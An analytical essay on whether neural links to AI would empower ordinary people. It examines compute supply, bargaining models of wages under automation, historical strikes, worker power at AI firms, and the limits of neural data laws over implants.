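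Demand is also growing quickly, and for larger models. The tokens that Google processes and the worldwide total have each grown about tenfold a year, against 3.4 times for capacity. If both rates held, demand would nearly triple each year relative to supply. The comparison is loose, as Epoch admits, because some of those tokens come from small, cheap models and some of the demand exists only because prices fell. But the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that supply is not keeping up. Anthropic has also cut some users' allowances at busy times.

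People with plenty of access to compute never seem to have enough. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. That can't go on for long, since a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase. Brockman told Key Context that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's most intense internal discussions are about who gets it. If people at one of the companies best supplied with compute still argue over it, billions of linked people probably would too.

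Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’* quotes Altman as saying that the cost of each unit of intelligence will keep falling while the frontier keeps rising, which "enables more and more use". Falling prices would therefore give everyone last year's frontier, but the owners of large data centers would have used the same efficiency gains to move on to the next one. In the contest model, a gain that multiplies everyone's ability equally leaves their shares of influence unchanged.

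The market already has tiers. ChatGPT Plus has stayed at $20 a month, but OpenAI has added a $200 plan above it. In June 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he thought frontier intelligence would always be the most expensive tier, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He also estimated that only 10 to 20 million people were using agents, while about a billion used ChatGPT. At the same event, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicted that companies would save the strongest models for managing and reviewing work and have cheaper ones do most of it.

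If compute runs short, Epoch expects prices for the largest models to rise, those models to go to the most profitable uses, such as coding, and everyday users to move to smaller models that keep improving. This may be fine for people who want help with daily life, but it is a serious problem for the proposal. Premise 2 compares ordinary people with the most powerful AI in existence at the time, and running a smaller model through an implant would not make it as powerful.

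### Would a better link need less compute?

A neural link would change how a request reaches the data center and how the answer comes back, but not the computation in between. The rack has to read the model's weights again for each token it generates, whether the user typed the request or thought it. A faster connection would save very little because the request is tiny. The typist in Zheng and Meister's example produces about 10 bits a second, while the rack moves 500 gigabytes to generate one token.

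A link could save compute by picking up the user's intention more accurately, so that a chatbot might get the answer right the first time. If half of all requests now are repeats or corrections, this would halve the compute needed. That would help, but it is a small saving compared with a gap of sixteen-fold or more.

Several things would increase the compute needed. Typing and reading take effort, which limits how often people use AI, and a link would remove much of that effort. Brockman has argued that the best way to use a computer may be to talk to it, and he expects easier interfaces to help increase use. Someone who received a steady 35 tokens a second for sixteen waking hours would use 2 million a day, twice as much as a Meta employee, and far more if their requests went to agents. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA says Vera Rubin boosts AI throughput per megawatt*, reports Nvidia's claim,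 based on data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, that agent work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

A system that knew what its user had been thinking would also need a long context. At 380 words a minute, a few hours of someone's thoughts come to more than 100,000 tokens. For requests that long, the newest chips can supply only about 5,300 tokens a day to each person. Software could summarize the earlier hours to save memory, but it would lose details.

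Buterin wanted a link that responds in milliseconds, but chips are efficient only when they serve many people together, and large batches make each person wait longer. In Epoch's uncalibrated formula, cutting the batch from 870 users to 100 makes each answer arrive about 40% faster but reduces the rack's total output by more than 80%. A link fast enough to feel like thought would probably need small batches, and therefore many more chips per person.

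The speed of human thought could limit how much compute the proposal needs. An AI that produced only what its user could take in at that speed would generate about 480,000 tokens in a sixteen-hour day. Supplying that to everyone would take about 46 billion tokens a second, which is eight times what the newest chips can produce with medium-length inputs and just over twice what they can produce with short ones. Within about two more years of growth, everyone could have such a modest companion. But models often generate long reasoning that the user never sees, and agents can work for hours unwatched. Two people with the same implant could therefore exchange the same number of words with their AI each day while one had a thousand times as much compute working on the answers.

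## Withholding augmented labor

People with only a small share of the world's compute could still bargain with its owners, as long as the owners needed their work. Workers have won higher pay by refusing to work, and a general strike in Belgium in 1893 won wider voting rights. Proponents of neural coupling can reasonably hope that more capable workers would win more, because owners would lose more when those workers went on strike. That depends on how well the owners could manage without them.

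### Why strikes work

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished structural power from associational power. Structural power comes from a worker's place in the economy, for example from having a skill that employers struggle to find. Associational power comes from organizing, for example in a union, a political party or a works council (an elected body representing a company's staff).

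Beverly Silver, another sociologist, divided structural power further in her book *Forces of Labour*, which Selwyn (2007) reviews sympathetically for a socialist journal in *Workers' power under global capitalism*. Silver distinguishes the marketplace power of workers with rare skills from the workplace power of workers whose stoppage would halt many other people's work, even if their own skills are common. Her main example is the car factory, where each workshop makes parts that go straight into assembly so that the company can hold little stock. If one workshop stops, the whole factory soon stops, and so do its suppliers.

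That helps explain the strikes at General Motors in 1936 and 1937. Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, a political group's website, retells Silver's account of how workers occupied a plant and set off a wave of strikes, although unemployment was high and few car workers belonged to a union. General Motors recognized the union in February 1937.

Car companies responded over the following decades by moving production abroad, but workers in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea eventually went on strike too. In São Paulo, real industrial wages rose by an average of 10% a year between 1985 and 1989 despite rising unemployment. A company that moves a factory still needs people to run it, and they can learn to strike, whereas a company that moves the work to a data center needs very few people.

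Workplace power also fails if the employer has a substitute ready. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, while supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept a reduced flight schedule running.

### What each side gets without the other

Economists often assume that a worker and an owner split equally whatever they gain by working together, a rule that the mathematician John Nash justified in 1950. Each side first gets its fallback (what it would have without a deal) and then half of what is left:

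wage = W + (output − W − F) / 2

W is the worker's fallback, F is the owner's, and output is what the two produce together. The table uses invented numbers.

| Situation | Output | W | F | Wage | Owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has no substitute for the worker | 100 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| AI alone can produce 60 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| AI alone can produce 90 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
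| Augmentation raises output to 200, and AI alone can produce 160 | 200 | 10 | 160 | 25 | 175 |
| AI alone can produce 60, and leaving also ends the worker's augmentation | 100 | 2 | 60 | 21 | 79 |

In the first row, the worker earns 55 because the owner would have nothing without her. In the third row, the owner can do almost as well without her, and she earns only her fallback. If F rose to 95, the owner would pay her at most 5. She would refuse, so there would be no job.

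The fourth row matters most for the proposal. The worker has become twice as productive, but the AI has also improved. Her wage is still 25, so her share of the output has fallen from a quarter to an eighth. Her wage equals half of W plus half of the difference between output and F. Augmentation therefore raises her pay only if it improves her fallback, or if it raises her joint output with the AI by more than it raises what the AI produces without her. If output rose to 200 while F stayed at 60, she would earn 75. Advocates of neural coupling are in effect predicting that case.

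The last row covers a worker who loses her link when she leaves, as she might if her employer or its supplier provided it. Her fallback drops to 2 and her wage to 21. On the first day of a strike, a worker in that position would also lose the system she had been thinking with.

An equal split assumes both sides can wait equally long. But a union with a strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a company whose AI keeps working during the strike.

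The formula also explains why unions help. Suppose ten people each contribute 100. If one of them leaves, the other nine can cover most of her work, so the owner's fallback against her is perhaps 90 and she earns 10. If all ten leave together, the fallback is zero and each can ask for 55. Augmenting the other nine makes her easier to replace. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble in which one person with AI did about as well on product ideas as two people without it. An augmented worker bargaining alone may therefore be weaker than before. In a joint walkout, no augmented coworkers remain to cover the work, and neural coupling might well make a walkout easier to organize. Of Wright's two kinds of power, the proposal is more likely to increase the associational kind.

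Wright also argued that strong unions can be good for owners. As workers become more organized, profits fall at first, but past some threshold they start to recover, because a strong union can organize training and persuade its members to accept new technology in exchange for job security. In the formula, this cooperation raises output. Companies adopting AI today have some reason to want it, but that reason weakens as F approaches output, since an owner who can run the business without its staff gains little from their cooperation.

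### When compute can do the same work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. As compute grows, its owners use it for every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

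Pay then has a ceiling. If replicating an accountant takes three units of compute, and each unit could earn 20 elsewhere, nobody will pay the accountant more than 60. Output keeps growing with the stock of compute while the ceiling stays fixed, so labor's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo caps that share at human compute divided by human and machine compute together. He uses estimates of the brain's speed from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low estimate, the world's 8.2 billion brains perform about 200 times as many operations as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the chips' total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass the brains' total in under six years, or in about thirteen at the high estimate. These dates are very rough and rest on the assumption that AI can do everything people do, which it can't yet.

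In the same model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo proves this by noting that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive employers have to offer them at least as much. He adds that the proof can fail if production also needs scarce things such as land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. The result also covers only total wages, so some groups could still lose badly.

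The zone is an argument about W. As Hale argued, people's fallback depends on what the law lets them use without an owner's permission. A population with no land of its own couldn't start a zone, and even if it could, it would have no leverage. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the world of his model "we would not be missed". Workers there could be paid more than they are now and still gain nothing by threatening to stop work.

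Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could collapse before AI can do everything. Their model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines become able to do more demanding tasks over time. At first, automation raises wages because it makes the economy richer while labor is still scarce. Beyond a certain point, so many people compete for the remaining tasks that labor is no longer scarce, and wages fall to the cost of having machines do the same work.

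Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, but if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, wages collapse once machines reach it. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, and wages collapsed in both cases. In another scenario, a sudden wave of automation drove wages down, but they recovered after the economy had built up enough capital to make workers scarce again.

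*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a milder forecast. With parameter values that fit existing estimates, AI raises wages while reducing labor's share of income. Wages fall only if AI can replace people more easily than those estimates suggest. The three models disagree about pay, but in all of them workers can become richer in absolute terms while their share of total income, which matters more in a contest for influence, shrinks.

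Compute is also scarce at the moment, which helps workers, because an owner who can't get enough chips, or has to pay a lot for them, has a lower F. The huge spending on data centers that would make augmentation available to everyone would therefore also make their labor easier to replace.

### Tasks that still need a person

Many economists think full substitution is a long way off, because production depends on its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this long calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. As long as some essential tasks need people, those people are valuable, however much of the rest machines can do.

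*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a single job, using a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a job consists of many tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some of the tasks, she can spend more time on the others and do them better.

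Suppose a job has ten tasks, perfect work is worth 100, and the worker does each task at a quality of 0.9. Her output is then 100 × 0.9^10, or about 35. The table shows how she fares as machines take over tasks, using the equal-split formula with a fallback of 10. The wages are an addition to Gans and Goldfarb's model, and all the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Output with her | Output without her | Her wage |
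|---|---|---|---|
| She does all ten tasks at 0.9 | 35 | 0 | 22 |
| Machines do nine at 0.99, and she does the tenth at 0.99 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Machines can also do the tenth, at 0.5 | 90 | 46 | 27 |
| Machines can do the tenth at 0.9 | 90 | 82 | No job |

Automating 90% of her tasks more than doubles her wage, because the owner still gets nothing without her. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of "exposure" to AI, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, overstate job losses. But she is best off just before machines learn the last task. In the final row, she is still better than the machine at that task, but the gain from employing her is less than her fallback of 10. Restrepo finds a similar pattern when advances in AI software, rather than the supply of compute, set the pace of automation. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums, and their wages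 drop suddenly once it can.

This example assumes that nobody else can do the tenth task. In an essay in Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans warns that the tasks left after automation may need less expertise than the automated ones, in which case more people can do them, and wages may fall while employment rises. The owner could then hire someone else if she withheld her labor.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI developers disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, estimate that at the level of individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines, but the tasks that stay with people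 then hold everything else back. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, Jones and Tonetti expect a delay of about 75 years before any explosive growth. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than they assume, and expects economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. If Jones and Tonetti are right, most people alive today would keep some leverage for their whole careers. Neither side can test its forecast yet, and past rates of automation may be a poor guide if AI can learn every kind of task.

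Some work might remain human because buyers want it to. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) distinguishes work that people value for the relationship, such as therapy, work they value for its origin, such as handmade pottery, and work where the law requires a person to answer for mistakes. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may keep judges and priests human, and that enough such jobs could hold wages up.

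McGurk and Khachaturov doubt that the market for handmade or personal work could support everyone who lost an office job. They also cite auction experiments in which even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay for an artwork. An artist with an AI system in her head might find it hard to sell her paintings as human-made. A neural link would be less of a problem in work that requires someone to be legally liable, since a linked doctor can still be sued.

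### What a person adds to the machine

The difference between output and F is the amount a person adds to what the AI could do alone. Researchers have measured something close to this by comparing human-AI teams with AI alone. In an early example from chess, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. For some years such teams could beat the best programs, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely helps.

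Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved the result when people had been better than the AI, and worsened it when the AI had been better. The losses came mostly in decisions, such as judging whether an image was fake. There were signs of gains in creating things, though few of the experiments covered that.

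The AI systems in those experiments are far behind current ones, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is more worrying for workers, because as AI improves, people make the results worse on more tasks. It need not always hold, and a task could be designed so that the person and the AI each do only what they do better.

A later experiment suggests that some of the loss comes from poor communication. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. The AI models they tested identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way. Users often left out important details or missed a correct suggestion.

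Proponents of neural coupling could fairly cite this result, because a link that conveyed everything the person knew might have prevented those mistakes. But that would only bring the pair up to the 95% that the AI reached alone. The person would have leverage only if their contribution raised the pair above that level.

People still contribute to longer and more complicated work. According to OpenAI figures from September 2026, reported by Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Without a person, the output on those tasks would presumably have been lower, and perhaps zero. The figure doesn't distinguish quick hints from help that was essential to finishing the task. The agents completed the rest, a large minority, without help, so a striking researcher would have little to withhold on those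 tasks.

### Strikes over AI

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, before AI could do its members' jobs, which was probably the right time. Under the resulting contract, AI can't count as a writer, studios must tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and no studio can force a writer to use it. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the contract left open whether studios may train AI models on writers' work. A model trained on the writers' scripts would make it easier for studios to do without them during the next strike.

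Video game performers won a contract clause that limits the fallback. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mostly over digital copies of performers' voices and movements. During a strike, the new contract lets performers suspend their consent to the creation of new material from those copies. This lowers F when the employer would rely on it. A similar clause for people with neural links might stop an employer from replacing strikers with AI that had learned from them.

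American dockworkers won a large pay rise in October 2024 with a three-day strike that closed ports from Maine to Texas. They later won a contract that restricts automated cranes and terminals. Dockworkers have unusual workplace power because ships need people to unload them and delayed cargo costs its owners money every day.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a new studio that never hired union writers could make its shows with AI. Dizikes (2026), in the MIT News article *Study*, reports research by Daron Acemoglu and a co-author, who found that American companies since 1980 have often automated the jobs of workers who earned more than similar workers elsewhere, even where that did little for productivity. A union that wins high wages therefore also gives employers more reason to invest in replacing its members.

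*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that bargaining inside one company can't stop companies from automating too much. A company that replaces its staff keeps the savings, but the staff then spend less, and most of that loss falls on other companies. Severance pay makes each replacement less profitable, so companies automate less, but still too much unless severance fully replaces the workers' lost income. Bargaining across a whole industry might do a little better, but displaced workers also buy less from other industries.

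People can also withhold information. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted representatives negotiate how AI companies may use it. This could suit people with neural links, who would produce a lot of valuable data. But a company can keep using data it has already copied, so contributors can withhold only what they produce next. The paper also calls for governments to confirm that this kind of cooperation doesn't break antitrust law.

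### Staff at AI companies

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days, and most of the directors had gone. The staff had an excellent alternative in Microsoft, whereas a board with no staff would have had little more than an empty company.

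This is weaker evidence for workers' power over capital than it looks. The staff's threat was credible because another owner of compute had offered them jobs. Many also held shares in OpenAI, and a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff and the investors wanted the same thing, and they defeated a nonprofit board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman held no shares.

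Google's staff have had mixed results when opposing the company's contracts. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google didn't renew the contract. In 2024, it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. The job market for software engineers was much weaker by then, which may partly explain the different outcome.

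An open letter on its own is weaker than a threat to resign because the signatories keep working. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, has this weakness unless people who could stop the work are willing to do so.

AI researchers look like a special case because there are few of them, competitors badly want to hire them, and they know each other well enough to act together quickly. If neural coupling gave billions of people similar skills, they would lose their marketplace power and nobody else would gain it. Even now, a researcher who leaves a frontier lab can't do the same work at home, so her fallback depends on other companies that own or rent enormous amounts of compute. Her employer is also trying to automate her job.

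Still, the special case of AI researchers could matter for everyone. As long as AI companies need them, a few thousand people can refuse to build something they think is dangerous or abusive, and their employers can't easily go on without them. But they might use this power for their own pay or their company rather than for the public.

### Would governments neglect people they don't need?

Some writers fear that AI would also improve governments' fallback when they bargain with the people they rule. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. A government that lives on taxes from its people has a selfish reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content, but that reason is weaker if it lives on oil. If AI produced most of a country's income, they argue, rulers and companies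 would have little reason to invest in people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to the economy and culture, and describes how people could lose power without a coup or a rebellious AI. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to run them. As AI takes over that work, institutions stop needing people. Votes and purchases then have less influence too, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and opinions.

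The argument seems strongest for force. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them. In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country after troops refused to attack crowds demanding that he go. Autonomous weapons can't refuse unless somebody has designed them to.

The evidence for an oil "curse" is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy after many governments took over control of oil income from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. If these comparisons apply to AI, the danger depends on who collects the income and how strong institutions are when it arrives.

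Critics can also point to pensioners, who mostly don't work but receive public pensions worth about 8% of GDP on average in rich countries. Pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. Drago and Laine could answer that workers' taxes fund these payments, and that nobody knows how long pensions would last if hardly anyone worked. It would probably be a mistake to assume that governments are generous only to people they need, or that their generosity would survive if they no longer needed people's work.

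Drago and Laine favour technology that people control and that extends what they can do, which is close to Buterin's version of the proposal. Such technology would protect people only while their rulers still needed their work. After that, people would have to rely on the vote and the courts.

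## Neural data laws and control of implants

People who wear implants already have some legal protection for their neural data, meaning the recordings a device makes of their nervous system and, under some laws, whatever a company infers from them. Since 2021, Chile has added protection for brain activity to its constitution, and six American states have passed laws on neural data. These laws give wearers far fewer rights over the decoder software, cloud account and AI model that an implant also needs.

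### The Chilean senator's headset

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that reads brain signals through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers, and because he used the free version of its software, he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The judges reasoned that a company may not use such recordings for any purpose, including research, that the person hasn't knowingly approved.

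Deleting the data was a good remedy for Girardi because he lost nothing when he stopped wearing the headset. It would be a poor remedy for someone who thought with the help of an implant, because the company could delete her data and close her account on the same day.

### What the laws require

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024, and California followed within months. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists Connecticut, Montana and Vermont as the next three, and Delaware's governor has since signed a sixth. Most of these laws add neural data to the "sensitive" category in a general privacy act, so companies must treat it more carefully than data such as shopping history.

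The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any recording from an identifiable person, though it doesn't mention neural data by name. It gives extra protection to health data, which normally includes an implant patient's recordings.

| Law | In force from | Which companies must comply | Main rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | May 2018 | Nearly any that handle data on people in the EU | Explicit consent or another listed justification | National regulators, and users in court |
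| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Those with data on 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they sell data | Consent before use | State and district attorneys |
| California, SB 1223 | January 2025 | Those with revenue above about $27 million, data on 100,000 residents, or most of their income from selling data | Users may limit use and opt out of sale | Privacy agency and attorney general |
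| Montana, SB 163 | October 2025 | Those that handle genetic data | Express consent, given separately for some uses | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 1295 | July 2026 | Any that handle residents' neural data | Consent before use | Attorney general |
| Delaware, HB 380 | January 2027 | Those with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if they earn over 20% of revenue from selling data | Consent, and the use must be necessary | Attorney general |
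| Vermont, S.71 | January 2028 | Those with sensitive data on 3,000 residents | Consent, and the use must be necessary | Attorney general |

California puts more of the work on users, who can tell a business to use their sensitive data only for what an average customer would expect (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). Until they do, the business may use it more widely. This right doesn't apply if the company isn't trying to infer anything about the person's characteristics, so a company that only turns brain signals into cursor movements could claim to be exempt. Delaware has the strictest rule on data sales. It bans them unless they are strictly necessary for a product the person asked for, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

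Two other texts matter less to users today. The MIND Act, which three Democratic US senators proposed in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules, but would not itself create any rights. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and warns against employers using the technology to monitor productivity, but it isn't binding.

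### What counts as neural data

California, Colorado and Montana protect signals from the whole nervous system, while Connecticut protects only those from the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). The difference matters for products such as Meta's wristband, which reads electrical activity in the forearm muscles that is closely linked to the brain's commands (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025, *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*). Connecticut's definition seems to exclude the wristband, while California's might include it. Whether Montana's law covers it is unclear because the law excludes "motor activity" as a mere effect of nerve signals.

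Colorado's definition is also flawed. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data used or intended for identification. A company that reads a patient's signals only to move a robotic arm could argue that it isn't identifying anyone. The patient could answer that the law lists neural data as biological data without any condition, and that the legislators found such data can always be linked to a particular person. A court could accept either argument.

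None of these definitions covers a company that guesses someone's mood from their typing, heart rate or eye movements. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing by a nonprofit that helped promote several of the laws, reports that legislators in California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut considered a broader rule and rejected it. The foundation advises other states against trying to pass one, arguing that this data is less sensitive than neural data and that different corporate interests oppose protecting each kind.

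Neural coupling would be a harder case for neural data laws because a request decoded from brain activity looks much like one the user typed. A log of everything a person asked an AI system to help them think about would probably reveal more than the raw signals, but it isn't clear that the log would count as neural data.

### Implants often fall outside

Legislators wrote these laws mainly with consumer headbands in mind. Colorado's legislators found that regulators already treat surgically implanted devices as medical tools, but that devices outside medicine had no data protection standards. Vermont's S.71 exempts health information that federal medical privacy law protects.

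The size thresholds exclude small companies too. With 26 patients, Neuralink is far below the thresholds in Colorado, Delaware and Vermont. Connecticut's law has no minimum, so a single patient there could be enough to bring the company under it.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added neural data to a genetic privacy law but left the law's definition of covered companies unchanged, as those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A company that only makes brain implants may therefore have no duties under the law, even though it defines "mental augmentation". The Neurorights Foundation calls SB 163 the first American legislation to address mental augmentation.

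Even where the Montana law applies, it makes an exception for clinical trials. Participants must sign a separate consent form, in type no smaller than 12 points, warning that they will have no right to see the data or have it destroyed. Most people with the newest implants are in trials, so these patients could have the fewest rights over their recordings, even though companies record their brains most closely.

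### Who can go to court

In the six states, users generally have to rely on officials to enforce these rules. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists two Illinois bills and an early version of Vermont's H.814 that would have let individuals sue.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), now law, comes closer than any other American text to protecting the mind itself and not just the data. It recognizes six rights, among them freedom of thought, protection from manipulation of brain activity, and the right to change one's mind about neurotechnology. But it doesn't define neurotechnology, place duties on any company or provide a penalty, so for now nobody can enforce it. Under the act, an advisory council is to propose definitions and further protections by January 2027.

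Vermont's other new law, S.71, imposes real duties but does not allow private lawsuits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) notes that legislators promised to consider allowing them if the attorney general doesn't get enough money to enforce the law.

From January 2027, California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data, except to ensure safety, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law matters for workers who might one day get a neural link through their job, and it would make it harder for an employer to train a replacement on its staff's brain activity. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that recorded 1,000 workers would risk $500,000 if each worker counted as one violation, a cost that a large company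 might accept. A separate California bill on neural data from brain-computer interfaces failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

### What a user can and can't do

The table assumes that the law covers the company. "No" means that the law itself gives no such right, though a contract might.

| Can the user… | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut | EU | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
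| see the raw signals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside trials | Yes | Yes | Not settled by the ruling |
| delete them? | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside trials | Yes | Usually | Yes, in Girardi's case |
| block their sale? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Probably |
| stop their use in training? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| move the decoder to another provider? | No, data only | No, data only | No | No, data only | No, data only | No |
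| refuse an update? | No | No | No | No | No | Untested |
| keep the device working if the company closes? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| share in the revenue? | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The laws help users with the first four questions, which are about records, but give them almost no help with the later ones, which are about a working system.

Several laws let a user take a copy of their data to a competitor. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also let people send data from their connected devices to another company. But the company keeps the decoder, which is software it has fitted to one person's signals. A new provider would have to build its own decoder, and could do so only if the implant would communicate with its software. By Emerson's rule, a right to take the recordings would reduce a user's dependence a little, but much less than a right to take the decoder would.

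A right to refuse updates could protect people from changes in how a device interprets them, and Chile's protection of mental integrity might support such a right. But refusing an update could also be risky. *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* notes that in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed security flaws in 465,000 pacemakers, which attackers could have used to drain the batteries or change the pacing. A patient who refused that repair would have kept a device that others could tamper with. A sensible rule might let people refuse new features but press them hard to accept security fixes.

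The same essay proposes a remedy for patients whose implant makers run out of money. Any company seeking US approval for a high-risk neural implant would deposit its source code, model weights and compiler keys (which let others build working software from the code) with a public trust. If the company went bankrupt or stopped supporting the device, the trust would publish everything so that others could maintain the device, though someone would still have to do that work and make spare parts. Like the essay's call for on-device software, the proposal would help someone with an artificial limb far more than someone linked to a frontier model.

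Europe has a weaker version of this protection. Since January 2025, a company that expects to stop supplying a medical device has had to give six months' warning if stopping could seriously harm patients. The warning gives doctors time to plan, but nobody has to keep the device running.

### Why deletion rarely reverses a trained model

When a company trains a decoder on many people's recordings, each person's influence is mixed with everyone else's across the model's weights. Deleting one person's recordings from the database afterwards does not change the weights, so the company still has a decoder trained partly on those recordings.

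The certain way to remove one person's influence from a model is to retrain it without their data, which costs about as much as training it the first time. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method that divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A deletion request then means retraining only one of the models. However, each model learns from less data, which can make the answers less accurate.

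Regulators can order more drastic measures. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But that remedy is for companies that broke the rules, so a user who agreed to training and later regrets it is in a weaker position. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

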